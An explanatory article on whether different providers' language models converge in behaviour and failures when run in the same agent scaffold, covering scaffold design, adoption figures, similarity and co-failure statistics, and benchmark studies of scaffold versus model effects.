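# Behavioral convergence of different AI models in the same agent scaffold

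## Agents, scaffolds and the reason for mixing models

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task through software. It can search files, run commands or open web pages over many steps without a person writing each instruction. The software around the model, called the scaffold, supplies the prompts and tools, records the work so far and sets the rules for stopping. Providers are the companies and groups that train models and offer them for use, such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. One scaffold can often run models from several providers.

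Behavioral convergence here means that different models act or fail more alike when they share a scaffold than when they do not. This matters to operators, the people and firms that run agents, because they may pay for a second provider's model in the hope that it will catch the first one's mistakes. If the shared scaffold causes both models to make the same mistakes, the second model adds cost but little protection.

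### One bug fix, step by step

*Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) starts from the fact that a model by itself produces only text. A separate program has to turn that text into actions. Suppose, for example, that a hotel's website charges guests for one night too many because of a bug in a function called `count_nights`, and the operator gives an agent the complaint and a copy of the code.

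The scaffold first combines its standing instructions, a description of each available tool and the complaint into a request, which it sends to the model. The reply contains a tool call, a structured piece of text that names a tool (search) and an argument (`count_nights`). The scaffold checks whether its rules permit the call, runs the search and adds the result, two matching files, to the conversation. Then it sends the conversation, which now includes the call and its result, back to the model. Joshi calls one request to the model, plus the tool runs that follow it, a step.

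In the second step the model reads the first file. In the third it supplies an edit that replaces one exact line with another. In the fourth it runs the tests, and one fails because the invoice page relied on the old count. The scaffold returns the error message, the model writes a second edit and runs the tests again, and they pass. It then replies with a short summary and no tool call, which many scaffolds treat as the end of the work. Others require a call to a special finishing tool. The run could also have ended earlier, at a step limit (about 100 in Joshi's own scaffold), at a spending cap, or because a person pressed Stop.

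The agent's trajectory on the task is the ordered record of these actions and their results. A configuration is one model in one scaffold with fixed settings. Every fact about the hotel's code reached the model through the scaffold, which could have returned one file instead of two or cut the error message short, but the model wrote both edits. Most disputes about convergence are about how much of an agent's behavior comes from the scaffold and how much comes from the model.

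### The parts of a scaffold

Many sources use "harness" where others use "scaffold". In *Harness Engineering*, Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026) describe an agent as a model plus a harness. They prefer to use "scaffold" for the structural code and "harness" for the finished product, but acknowledge that the two words are nearly synonymous in practice.

Their study analyzes the source code of eleven systems, including the scaffolds that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Mistral build for their own models. *Inside the Scaffold* (Rombaut, 2026) does the same for 13 open-source coding agents. The examples in this table come from these two studies, which describe design choices but don't measure how well the agents perform.

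| Part | What it governs | A simple form | An elaborate form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | The actions open to the model | Aider: none; the user picks the files and the model writes edits as text | Moatless Tools: 37 kinds of action, about 15 in a typical session |
| Prompts | The text that frames the task | mini-SWE-agent: one template | Codex CLI: notes that it extracts from earlier sessions |
| Control flow | Which step comes next, and who chooses it | Agentless: a fixed pipeline of ten stages | Moatless Tools: a tree search that scores alternative lines of work |
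| Context management | How much of the record the model sees | mini-SWE-agent: all of it, until the run crashes | Gemini CLI: a summary, then a further request to check what the summary lost |
| Budgets and stopping rules | When the run ends | mini-SWE-agent: limits on cost and steps | OpenHands: also a detector for five patterns of getting stuck |

Scaffolds differ widely in how many tools they give the model. SWE-agent, a research system from Princeton and Carnegie Mellon, offers three by default and 35 with all 15 optional bundles. Among the newer scaffold versions that Barbaste and colleagues examined, Pi has 7 tools, Claude Code 43 and Hermes 69. More tools do not necessarily let a model do more. The only tool in mini-SWE-agent is a command line, which lets a model do nearly everything that the longer lists provide for.

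Context management varies in kind as well as in amount. A model can read only so much text at once, and a long task overruns the limit. Rombaut found seven ways of dealing with this, which go by the name of compaction:

- do nothing and let the run crash;
- drop old tool results by a fixed rule;
- give each stage of the work its own short record;
- fill the available space from the newest entries backward;
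- have a model summarize the history once it passes a set length;
- summarize, then check the summary for losses;
- let the model itself ask for a summary.

In the hotel example, the choice could determine whether the error message about the invoice page is still in the model's context when it writes its second edit.

Scaffolds have become similar in what they let the model do. Nine of Rombaut's 13 agents let the model choose the next action, and a tenth does so within fixed stages. All ten can read, search, edit and execute code. Edit formats have partly converged too, with five of the 13 agents using some version of exact replacement, where the model supplies the old string and the new one. Rombaut thinks several teams independently discovered that models handle exact matching more reliably than line numbers.

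Sharing a scaffold may give two models less in common than expected, for two reasons. First, some scaffolds adapt to the model. Aider has 13 edit formats and selects one according to the model's abilities, and OpenCode chooses between two. An operator who swaps the model in such a scaffold may also change the interface without noticing. Second, some scaffolds do very little. Barbaste and colleagues point out that mini-SWE-agent, at roughly 100 lines of code, has reported scores in the same range as systems a thousand times its size. The comparison is loose because the scores come from different models and dates, but it suggests that much of the code in a large scaffold serves purposes other than solving the task, such as safety controls and user interfaces. Two models that share a large scaffold therefore may not share much guidance on how to work.

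### Why operators mix providers

The argument for using a second provider is an old one from engineering. A backup is most useful when it does not fail under the same conditions as the system it backs up. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025), written at Australia's Gradient Institute, lists "monoculture collapse" among six ways groups of agents fail. Agents built on similar models have similar weaknesses, so one awkward input can make them all fail at once. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) applies this to agents that pass work to one another. If the first agent makes an error, a second agent on the same model is likely to have the same blind spot and is less able to correct it.

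Several scaffolds implement versions of this idea. When an attempt fails, SWE-agent and AutoCodeRover can rotate to a different model, which starts the task from scratch. Moatless Tools can use one model to propose actions and another to score them. DARS-Agent uses a single model for both jobs, and Rombaut remarks that its critic therefore has the generator's biases. Codex CLI, OpenAI's own scaffold, has a separate model rate the risk of each tool call from 0 to 100 and blocks calls rated above 80. That model is also from OpenAI, so a scaffold can use a separate reviewer without using a different provider.

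However, an agent can use several models without getting a second opinion from any of them. Ten of Rombaut's 13 agents can send different work to different models, usually to save money. For example, a cheap model summarizes the history while an expensive one reasons about the code.

There are two reasons to doubt that mixing providers works as intended. The first concerns the models themselves and would apply even without a scaffold. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that models from different providers pick the same wrong answers more often than expected by chance, and warns that the number of providers may overstate a system's real diversity.

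The other doubt is that the scaffold may cause different models to fail in the same way. Suppose the search tool in the hotel example returns only the first matching file. Any model that relies on this search would miss the invoice page. Similarly, a step limit that expires before the second edit would stop a slow model from any provider. But models can respond differently to the same obstacle. One might use only the single search result, while another lists the whole directory and finds the second file. The strength of this doubt therefore depends on how many failures come from something the scaffold withholds from every model, and how many come from choices it leaves open.

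*Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), a case study of the benchmark CORE-Bench, shows that the scaffold can have a large effect on whether a model completes a task. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 failed 19 tasks in a scaffold called CORE-Agent but passed each of them in at least one other scaffold. Some of these successes may be partly due to luck, since each additional scaffold gave the model another attempt. The more important limitation for an operator who mixes models is that the result covers only one model, so it does not settle whether another provider's model would fail the same 19 tasks in CORE-Agent.

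### How widely agents share a scaffold

The best 2026 figures show that developers use several scaffolds, though use is heavily concentrated. They do not support the premise, which sometimes underlies worries about a common scaffold, that everybody already uses the same one. JetBrains' *AI Coding Agents* (2026) reports a survey of more than 15,000 professional developers. Between May and July 2026, 39 percent used Claude Code at work, 21 percent GitHub Copilot, 16 percent Codex, 12 percent Cursor, 7 percent OpenCode and 6 percent Google's Antigravity. Claude Code was the main tool for 31 percent. JetBrains sells coding agents itself, but it weighted the sample to correct for familiarity with its products, and its method is the soundest available.

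Claude Code has a larger share in counts of public code. In *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects*, Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026) searched about 12,800 recent projects for traces of agents. They found 47 tools in total, with Claude Code in 6,443 projects, three times as many as Copilot. In their earlier study, *Agentic Much?* (2026), the top five tools made up more than 80 percent of adoption. In *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026), Claude Code accounts for half of the commits (saved changes to code) that could be assigned to a listed set of agents. Amplifying's *State of the Coding Agent Market* (2026) puts Claude Code's share of visible output at 83 percent.

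These numbers measure different quantities, and the 83 percent mostly reflects which agents sign their work. Claude Code signs its commits by default, while Codex leaves no public mark when a developer runs it from the command line. Amplifying also counts commits for some agents and pull requests (proposals to merge a batch of changes) for others, and it advises against reading the result as a ranking.

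Even a perfect count of the tools developers use would not show how often different providers' models run in the same scaffold. Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI are scaffolds that providers build around their own models. Most developers who use Claude Code presumably also use Anthropic's models, so both the scaffold and the models make their agents alike. Mixing many providers' models in one scaffold happens mainly in open systems such as OpenCode and OpenHands. In December 2026, the *OpenHands* page on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many providers, listed 192 models in use inside that scaffold, and the top ten came from eight providers. But two versions of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash accounted for about 86 percent of the top ten's traffic. These figures cover only requests sent through OpenRouter.

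Nobody appears to have published a good figure for how many operators run several providers' models in one scaffold, or how many do so to have one model check another.

Scaffolds with different names may also have much in common. Barbaste and colleagues compared versions of the same systems from April and July 2026 and found that builders had copied directly from each other. Codex copied Claude Code's terms for hooks (the points at which a user can attach custom commands) word for word. OpenHands added support for Claude Code's plugin format. Several tools now also read the same instruction file, AGENTS.md, from a project's folder, so a developer who switches between them can keep part of the prompt. An operator who wants two scaffolds that really differ would therefore have to compare their parts. Conversely, OpenHands can now run the complete Claude Code, Codex or Gemini CLI scaffold as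 an interchangeable backend, so one product name may cover several scaffolds.

### Alike in scores, in actions or in failures

Agents can resemble each other in their scores, their behavior, or the tasks they fail, and none of these implies the others. For example, two agents that each solve 50 of 100 tasks will together solve only 50 if they fail the same tasks, but all 100 if each solves the tasks the other fails.

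*Harness or Model?* (Arjmandi, 2026) tests one model in two scaffolds. On 80 programming tasks, Claude Opus 4.8 solved 48.8 percent in Anthropic's own scaffold and 50.0 percent in a neutral one called deepagents. But the Anthropic scaffold was 9.0 percentage points behind on tasks from code repositories and 23.7 points ahead on contest problems. Arjmandi chose this split after seeing the data, and only 19 tasks were contest problems, so the size of the gap is uncertain. The result is still reason enough not to infer equal failures from equal scores.

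*Failure as a Process* (2026) compares 21 configurations of coding agents with pass rates from 19 to 45 percent. Misuse of information was the most common cause of failure in every configuration, accounting for between 44 and 80 percent of failed trajectories. This shared cause doesn't show whether the agents failed on the same tasks, which is what matters to an operator who relies on a second model to catch what the first one missed.

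Similarity in actions is also distinct from similarity in results. Two models may both search, read, edit and test in the same order, but one may write the correct line and the other a wrong one. Or they may work quite differently and both run out of steps. A claim that a scaffold makes models converge also requires evidence that the same models are less alike in separate scaffolds. If they are equally alike there, the similarity came from the models rather than the scaffold.

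## How convergence and independence are measured

Testing for convergence requires a numerical measure of how similar two agents are. Actions and failures need different statistics because a trajectory contains many actions, but the failure record has only one entry per task, showing whether the agent solved it.

### Comparing actions

Scaffolds give the same action different names. Changing a file may appear as a call to an editing tool in one log and as a line of shell script in another, so comparing tool names would partly measure differences in labeling. In *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories*, Badertdinov and Golubev (2026) wrote fixed rules that sort every tool call into one of ten categories, such as searching, reading a file, changing a file or running tests. On a sample of 500 actions, the categories assigned by the rules matched the consensus of six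 language models 82.4 percent of the time.

With the actions sorted, each agent has a distribution: the share of its actions that falls into each type. Entropy measures how evenly an agent spreads its actions over the types. If p(v) is the share of type v, then

H(p) = −Σ p(v) log₂ p(v)

in bits. An agent that only ever does one thing has an entropy of zero, and one that divides its actions equally among four types has an entropy of 2. Jensen-Shannon divergence compares two agents, p and q. It takes the entropy of their average distribution and subtracts the average of their own entropies:

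JSD(p, q) = H((p + q)/2) − ½H(p) − ½H(q)

Suppose two agents each take eight actions on the hotel bug. Agent A searches twice, reads four times, edits twice and never runs the tests. Agent B searches, reads, edits and runs the tests twice each.

| | Search | Read | Edit | Test | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 | 1.50 |
| Agent B | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 2.00 |
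| Average of the two | 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 1.906 |

The divergence is 1.906 − 0.75 − 1.00 = 0.156 bits. Identical distributions would give 0, and two agents with no type of action in common would give 1.

These numbers depend on how finely a study divides the actions, so they aren't directly comparable across studies. *Agent trajectories as programs* (Oderinwale, 2026) uses a vocabulary of recurring procedures that is much finer than four types. With that vocabulary, a small model trained on the output of Claude 3.7 was at a distance of 0.25 from its teacher, about half the distance between other pairs of models.

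The distribution of actions ignores order and length, so an agent that tests before it edits can have the same distribution as one that tests afterward. Oderinwale therefore also counts pairs of successive actions, and Badertdinov and Golubev add measures such as the total number of actions and the number of steps after the last useful one. A divergence is also weak evidence about the models when the scaffold chooses the actions. Oderinwale measured an entropy of 5.56 bits for Claude 3.5 in SWE-agent and exactly zero in Agentless, which follows a fixed pipeline. If a second model's record in Agentless also reduced to that one procedure, the divergence between the models would be zero even if they wrote very different code.

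### Comparing failures

To compare two agents' failures, researchers start with a table of how many tasks both agents failed (n₁₁), only the first failed (n₁₀), only the second failed (n₀₁), and neither failed (n₀₀). *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) compares several statistics computed from this table, four of which are important here.

- The joint failure rate is n₁₁ divided by the number of tasks. If the agents fail independently, it equals the product of their two failure rates.
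- The Jaccard overlap is n₁₁/(n₁₁ + n₁₀ + n₀₁). Of the tasks that at least one agent failed, it is the share that both failed.
- The phi coefficient is the ordinary correlation between the two agents' failures, with each failure coded as 1 and each success as 0. With the counts written as shares of all tasks, and p_A and p_B as the two failure rates, it is (p₁₁p₀₀ − p₁₀p₀₁) / √(p_A(1 − p_A)p_B(1 − p_B)). Independence gives 0, and identical failures give 1.
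- The log odds ratio is the natural logarithm of n₁₁n₀₀/(n₁₀n₀₁). The ratio inside the logarithm is the odds that one agent fails when the other has failed, divided by the odds that it fails when the other has succeeded. Independence again gives 0. Bhardwaj and colleagues add one half to each count, which keeps the result finite when a count is zero.

The joint failure rate, the Jaccard overlap and phi all shift simply because two agents fail at different rates. In an invented example with 300 tasks, agent A fails 60, and its partner fails 60 in one case and 150 in the other.

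| | Both fail | Only A | Only partner | Neither | Joint rate | Jaccard | Phi | Log odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal partner | 30 | 30 | 30 | 210 | 10.0% | 0.33 | 0.38 | 1.95 |
| Weaker partner | 50 | 10 | 100 | 140 | 16.7% | 0.31 | 0.33 | 1.95 |

The odds ratio is 7 in both rows, so by that measure the failures are equally associated. The joint rate still rises because an agent that fails more often shares more failures with any other agent. The Jaccard overlap falls because the weaker partner fails 100 tasks that A does not, which enlarges the denominator. Phi falls because unequal failure rates limit its maximum value. Even if the weaker partner failed all 60 tasks that A failed, phi could not exceed 0.5 and the Jaccard overlap could not exceed 0.4.

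Differences in failure rates can reverse a conclusion based on Jaccard overlap. Bhardwaj and colleagues paired one model with a second from the same vendor and with another from a different vendor, on retail and financial tasks. Judged by Jaccard overlap, failures were more alike across vendors (0.79) than within the same vendor (0.74). But the second model from the same vendor failed 51 percent of its tasks, compared with 37 percent for the other vendor's model. The log odds ratios were 4.88 for the same vendor and 4.67 for different vendors, which were not statistically distinguishable.

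I would not conclude from this that the log odds ratio is always the better statistic.

An operator who wants to know how many of one agent's failures a second agent will miss needs the joint rate or the Jaccard overlap, because a weak second agent misses more. The log odds ratio suits a researcher who asks whether two agents fail together more often than their separate failure rates would imply. Overlap is a problem only when one agent backs up another. Bhardwaj and colleagues prove that when both agents in a two-agent chain must succeed, positively correlated failures make the chain more reliable than independence would predict.

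For larger groups, *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) uses a test from the Knight-Leveson experiment, a 1986 study of programs written by people. The test uses each program's failure rate to calculate how many inputs would cause two or more programs to fail if they failed independently, and compares that number with the observed count.

None of these statistics shows whether two agents gave the same wrong answer. If the agents give different wrong answers, their disagreement can still alert the operator.

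### The effective number of agents

The effective number of agents converts a correlated group into the number of independent agents that would give as much evidence. For N agents whose failures have an average pairwise correlation r, it is

N / (1 + (N − 1)r)

*The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) traces the formula to Kish's 1965 work on clustered samples. The derivation assumes that each agent's result has variance s² and that pairs of results have an average correlation of r. The average of N results then has variance s²(1 + (N − 1)r)/N, and the average of M independent results has variance s²/M. Setting the two equal and solving for M gives the formula.

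Five agents with r = 0.5 are equivalent to 5/3, or about 1.67, independent agents. Increasing the number to 100 raises this only to 1.98, because the effective number can never exceed 1/r, which is 2 here.

In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) applied the formula to ten language models that judged which of two answers was better. The average correlation between their errors was 0.21, so the ten were worth about 3.5 independent judges. The paper warns that this number does not predict how accurate a majority vote will be. In its data, a mixed group of eleven judges was worth 3.83 independent judges and reached 91.5 percent accuracy by majority vote, while three stronger judges were worth only 1.41 and reached 93.3 percent.

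The formula uses only the average correlation across pairs, so the pairs don't all have to be equally correlated. But that average can hide a small cluster of agents that fail together, and Hossain and colleagues found that such a cluster can make majority decisions less reliable even as the measured correlation falls. For failures, r is the average phi coefficient, so the effective number also changes when agents fail at different rates.

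The meaning of r also depends on whether it is calculated from the models' errors or from their answers. *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) estimates r at about 0.52 for the answers of five models, which makes them equivalent to about 1.6 independent models. But models also agree when they are right, so two models that never made a mistake would have perfectly correlated answers and would count as one under the formula.

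### Why independent agents fail together

Sources differ on whether separate runs of one model are correlated. Bertalanič and Fortuna write that independent samples have zero correlation by construction. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) attributes a positive correlation between runs to differences in task difficulty. Both can be true if runs are uncorrelated on a fixed task but positively correlated across a set of tasks. A model from the 1980s addresses this distinction.

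Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, asked how much safety an operator gains from running several programs that separate teams wrote to the same specification. They defined θ(x) as the probability that a randomly chosen program fails on input x. Later authors call θ the difficulty function. For agents, x is a task, and each run corresponds to a new randomly chosen program.

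On any one task, two agents fail independently, so both fail with probability θ(x)². Averaged over all tasks, the joint failure rate is

E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

where E is the average over tasks and Var the variance. The first term is what independence predicts. The second is never negative, and it is zero only if all tasks are equally difficult.

Suppose 80 percent of tasks are easy, with a failure chance θ of 0.05 for each of two agents, and 20 percent are hard, with a θ of 0.80. Each agent fails on 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.80 = 20 percent of tasks. If failures were independent across the whole set, both agents would fail on 0.20 × 0.20 = 4 percent of tasks. If failures are independent only within each difficulty level, both fail on 0.8 × 0.05² + 0.2 × 0.80² = 13 percent. The difference, 0.09, is the variance of θ across tasks.

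The agents don't influence each other. One agent's failure is just evidence that the task is hard. Hard tasks make up 80 percent of the first agent's failures, so when it fails, the chance that the second agent fails too rises from 20 to 65 percent. Phi is 0.56. The log odds ratio, which is unaffected by unequal failure rates, is also far above zero, at 2.96. Five such agents are equivalent to 1.54 agents whose failures are uncorrelated.

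A high correlation by itself is therefore weak evidence that two agents share a blind spot. One remedy is to adjust for item difficulty, which Hossain and colleagues measured with a separate group of weaker judges. After the adjustment, the correlation between the strongest judges barely changed on one dataset (from 0.465 to 0.467) and fell from 0.42 to 0.38 on another. Difficulty measured this way explained little of the correlation, though different items might be hard for the strong judges.

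Varying task difficulty also limits how much voting can reduce failures. In the example with easy and hard tasks, a majority vote of three agents fails on 18.5 percent of tasks, compared with 10.4 percent if failures were independent. The failure rate rises to 18.9 percent with five agents and approaches 20 percent, the rate for a single agent, as more are added. Most agents are wrong on the hard tasks, so extra votes make a wrong majority more likely. Eckhardt and Lee showed that this can happen whenever more than half of the programs fail on some inputs.

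The model's results are averages over all the programs that teams might have written, so two particular programs may fail on entirely separate inputs. The model gives an expectation for a new pair, but it can't replace measuring the pair an operator actually uses.

### When the development methods differ

Eckhardt and Lee assumed that all the programs come from the same process. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, allowed for different development methods, each with its own difficulty function. For a program from method A and another from method B, the expected joint failure rate is

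E[θ_A θ_B] = E[θ_A] E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The covariance is positive if the two methods tend to fail on the same tasks, and negative if each tends to do well on tasks where the other does poorly. With a negative covariance, joint failures can in principle be rarer than if the methods failed independently.

In the example, suppose B also fails 20 percent of the time, with the same two failure chances. If A and B find the same tasks hard, they both fail on 13 percent of tasks, as before. If half of B's hard tasks are also hard for A, they both fail on 7.4 percent. If none are, they both fail on 1.75 percent, which is below the 4 percent expected if the agents failed independently.

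*Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) treats the Eckhardt-Lee model as the most pessimistic case of this broader model. The review warns against simply assuming a negative covariance. It adds that a different method can be so much worse that a pair with one program from each method fails together more often than two programs from the better method.

A method here means the whole set of constraints on how someone develops a program. Ron and colleagues apply this idea to coding agents, treating the scaffold, the model and the programming language as parts of the method. Two models in the same scaffold therefore have partly different methods. Whether the scaffold aligns their failures depends on how it changes the two difficulty functions. A search tool that hides the second matching file raises both models' failure chance on the tasks where that file matters,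 and so tends to raise the covariance. A scaffold that adds five percentage points to every model's failure chance on every task makes joint failures more common but leaves the covariance unchanged.

Littlewood and colleagues thought the difficulty function was unlikely to be measurable in practice, because measuring it would take many independently written programs. This is much less of an obstacle for agents, because running a configuration ten times on each task gives a rough estimate of its chance of failing that task.

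### A design that isolates the scaffold

Rombaut points out that earlier studies of trajectories compared agents that differed in both model and scaffold, so they cannot show which of the two caused a difference. A study can separate the two effects by running models A and B in each of scaffolds S and T on the same tasks, and repeating every run. Any two runs of the same task then share both model and scaffold, only the model, only the scaffold, or neither.

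| | Same scaffold | Different scaffolds |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | A in S, run twice (rerun baseline) | A in S with A in T |
| Different models | A in S with B in S | A in S with B in T |

The rerun baseline is how much results differ when the same configuration is simply run again. Each question needs its own comparison:

| Question | Comparison |
|---|---|
| Does sharing a scaffold make different models more alike? | Different models in one scaffold, against different models in different scaffolds |
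| Do models keep their own habits in a shared scaffold? | Different models in one scaffold, against reruns |
| Does the scaffold change what a given model does or fails? | One model in different scaffolds, against reruns |
| Does changing the model or the scaffold bring more independence? | Different models in one scaffold, against one model in different scaffolds |
| Does the scaffold change scores? | Each model's failure rate in S, against its rate in T |

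Only the comparison in the top row tests for behavioral convergence. Suppose the average divergence in actions is 0.05 bits between reruns of the same configuration, 0.15 between different models in one scaffold, and 0.30 between different models in different scaffolds. Sharing a scaffold halves the divergence between models, but they still diverge three times as much as reruns do. If both figures for different models were 0.15, there would be no convergence, however similar the agents looked.

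For failures, the rerun baseline shows how much protection an operator could get by running the same model again. In the example with easy and hard tasks, two runs of one configuration have a phi of 0.56. If a second model with the same failure rate also has a phi of 0.56 with the first, it offers no more protection than a rerun.

The joint failure rate can mislead in this design when one scaffold is harder than the other. Suppose both models fail 40 percent of tasks in S and 20 percent in T, and all failures are independent. Pairs that share a scaffold fail together on 16 percent of tasks in S and 4 percent in T, an average of 10 percent. Pairs in different scaffolds fail together on 8 percent. The difference looks like convergence, but the covariance and log odds ratio are zero for every pair, so using either measure avoids the error.

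Agents need to be rerun because their behavior varies a great deal from run to run. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) collected 60,000 trajectories from three models in two scaffolds. Scores based on one run per task varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on the run. Some variation remained even at temperature 0, which is meant to make a model's word choice deterministic. Trajectories often separated within the first few percent of their text, and small early differences grew into different strategies. In small studies, the noise can be as large as the effect. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) used 15 tasks per configuration and found that changing the scaffold moved one model's score by up to 0.267, while single-trial noise was 0.133 in one configuration.

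Badertdinov and Golubev measured how much actions vary between reruns by repeatedly splitting the runs of one configuration into two halves and comparing the halves as if they came from different agents. The halves differed on at least one of six behavioral measures in 30.5 percent of splits, but on three or more in only 0.8 percent. A difference on one measure is therefore poor evidence that two models behave differently. Bhardwaj and colleagues used a similar check for failures. They kept one pair of agents on the same model while changing a third agent, and found no significant change in the pair's statistics in any of 15 comparisons.

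Some studies already use a crossed design. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) planned 6,255 runs, testing five models in three scaffolds with three attempts at each of 139 questions from GAIA, a test for general-purpose assistants. It fixed its main analyses in advance and repeated runs only if they crashed, not if they gave a wrong answer. Its main statistic, the gap in accuracy between scaffolds, cannot reveal convergence because a scaffold can change which tasks an agent solves without raising its total score, as *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) reports. Measuring convergence would require co-failure tables built from the results for each question.

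Other datasets contain the right kinds of comparison but don't cross them. *Trajectory-Aware Benchmark Subset Selection for Cost-Efficient Software Engineering Agent Regression Testing* (Ayyad, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses 45 reruns of one agent, six runs of OpenHands with different models or settings, and seven runs across five scaffolds. The reruns used a different benchmark from the other runs, so they can't serve as a baseline for them. In the experiment by Ron and colleagues, four of the five scaffolds ran only their own vendor's models, so the effects of scaffold and vendor are hard to separate.

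Even in a fully crossed design, the effect of a scaffold is hard to isolate when a developer has trained a model in one of the scaffolds. *DCAS* (2026) found that every fine-tuned model it tested did worse in at least one scaffold other than its training scaffold. If model A was trained in scaffold S and model B in scaffold T, moving either model to the other scaffold changes both the scaffold and the model's familiarity with it. Adding a third scaffold in which neither model was trained would help separate the two effects.

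## How far scaffolds and models each move benchmark scores

An agent's score on a benchmark depends on its model, its scaffold, how well the two suit each other, and luck. Some studies find that the scaffold matters more than the model, and others find that it hardly matters. They disagree mostly because they compare different models and scaffolds. Neither result shows whether a shared scaffold makes models behave more alike.

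### Splitting a score into four parts

Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026), in *MedicalHarness*, use a standard analysis of variance to separate the four influences. If ȳ_mhs is the average score of model m in scaffold h on run s, then

ȳ_mhs = μ + α_m + β_h + γ_mh + ε_mhs

Here μ is the average of all the scores. The model effect α_m is the model's average over all scaffolds and runs minus μ, and the scaffold effect β_h is the scaffold's average over all models and runs minus μ. The interaction γ_mh is what remains of a model-scaffold pair's average after subtracting μ, α_m and β_h. It is positive when a scaffold suits a model unusually well. The term ε_mhs is a single run's score minus its pair's average.

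If every model runs in every scaffold equally often, the squares of these terms, added up over all runs, sum exactly to the total variation:

SS_T = SS_M + SS_H + SS_MH + SS_E

Dividing each part by the total gives its share. Suppose models A and B score 50 and 52 in one scaffold and 70 and 72 in another, with no variation between runs. The average is 61, the model effects are −1 and +1, the scaffold effects are −10 and +10, and the interaction is zero. Summed over the four scores, the squared effects are 4 for the model and 400 for the scaffold, so the scaffold accounts for 99 percent of the variation.

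Wang and colleagues ran five open-weight models (models that anyone can download) in five scaffolds on 107 medical tasks, three times each. On average across four kinds of task, the model accounted for 58 percent of the variation, the scaffold for 12 percent, the interaction between model and scaffold for 12 percent, and differences between runs for 18 percent.

The shares varied a lot by task. When agents had to find facts in long patient histories, the scaffold accounted for 25 percent of the variation and the interaction for another 15. On clinical data workflows, where agents rarely succeeded, differences between runs accounted for 40 percent and the model for 36.

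Much of the scaffold's effect was on whether the agent answered at all. In the calculation and patient-history tasks, a model's answer rate differed between scaffolds by up to 54 percentage points. On questions it answered in every scaffold, its scores usually differed by only 2 to 6 points.

### Evidence that scaffolds matter a great deal

The largest effect in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* is a gap of 28 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.7 on the harder of two question sets. The model answered 56 percent correctly in ReAct, a simple loop that alternates reasoning with actions, and 84 percent in a scaffold where it takes the roles of planner, actor and rater in turn. These figures exclude attempts interrupted by a fault in Anthropic's interface. If those attempts count as failures, the gap falls to 14 points.

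The ReAct scaffold also had different tools, with a web browser instead of a search tool and no text editor. The planner-actor-rater scaffold shared its tools with a third scaffold, which writes a full plan before it acts, so comparing those two isolates the effect of control flow better. Based on the study's counts, their scores on the same questions, again excluding interrupted attempts, differed by 1 point for Opus, 3 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 4 for GPT-5.5, 11 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 26 for Claude Haiku 4.5. Control flow can clearly matter, but much of the 28-point difference for Opus may come from the tools.

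Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, make the strongest general claim, the Binding Constraint Thesis. They argue that for long tasks and leading models of similar ability, changing the scaffold often moves the score at least as much as changing the model. They reason that a better model makes fewer mistakes but cannot supply feedback that the scaffold leaves out.

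They tested the thesis with three models in three scaffolds on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bugs in public code.

| | Minimal scaffold | Improved scaffold | Full scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5 | 56.5 | 65.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0 | 58.5 | 63.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 60.5 |

On average, the variance between scaffolds was 7.8 times the variance between models. But Zhang and colleagues picked these models for their similar scores on a coding leaderboard, which almost guarantees a small model effect. They also built the minimal scaffold without retries, context compression or checks, so there was a lot to improve.

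Two models reportedly switched order in six of nine comparisons between scaffolds. Three of those reversals depend on a half-point lead, which is one attempt in 200.

The same paper cites results from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public comparison of agents on nine benchmarks. On a 50-task version of SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 68 percent of tasks in SWE-agent and 34 percent in a general-purpose scaffold. GPT-5 solved 46 percent in SWE-agent and 12 percent in the general-purpose scaffold. The 34-point gap for each model is very large, although we should expect a scaffold designed for bug fixing to do better at it than a general-purpose one.

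*How good is your harness?* finds that on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks, choosing the best scaffold raises scores about as much as choosing the best model. This differs from comparing typical choices, because the result depends on how many models and scaffolds there are to choose from. The paper also finds that some scaffolds work better with some models than with others. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) reports, for example, that on Terminal-Bench Claude beat GPT in OpenHands but lost to it in three other scaffolds, by as much as 30 points in Pi. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey that examines the same benchmark, finds large gaps between scaffolds but concludes that agents still need a model that can plan and debug well.

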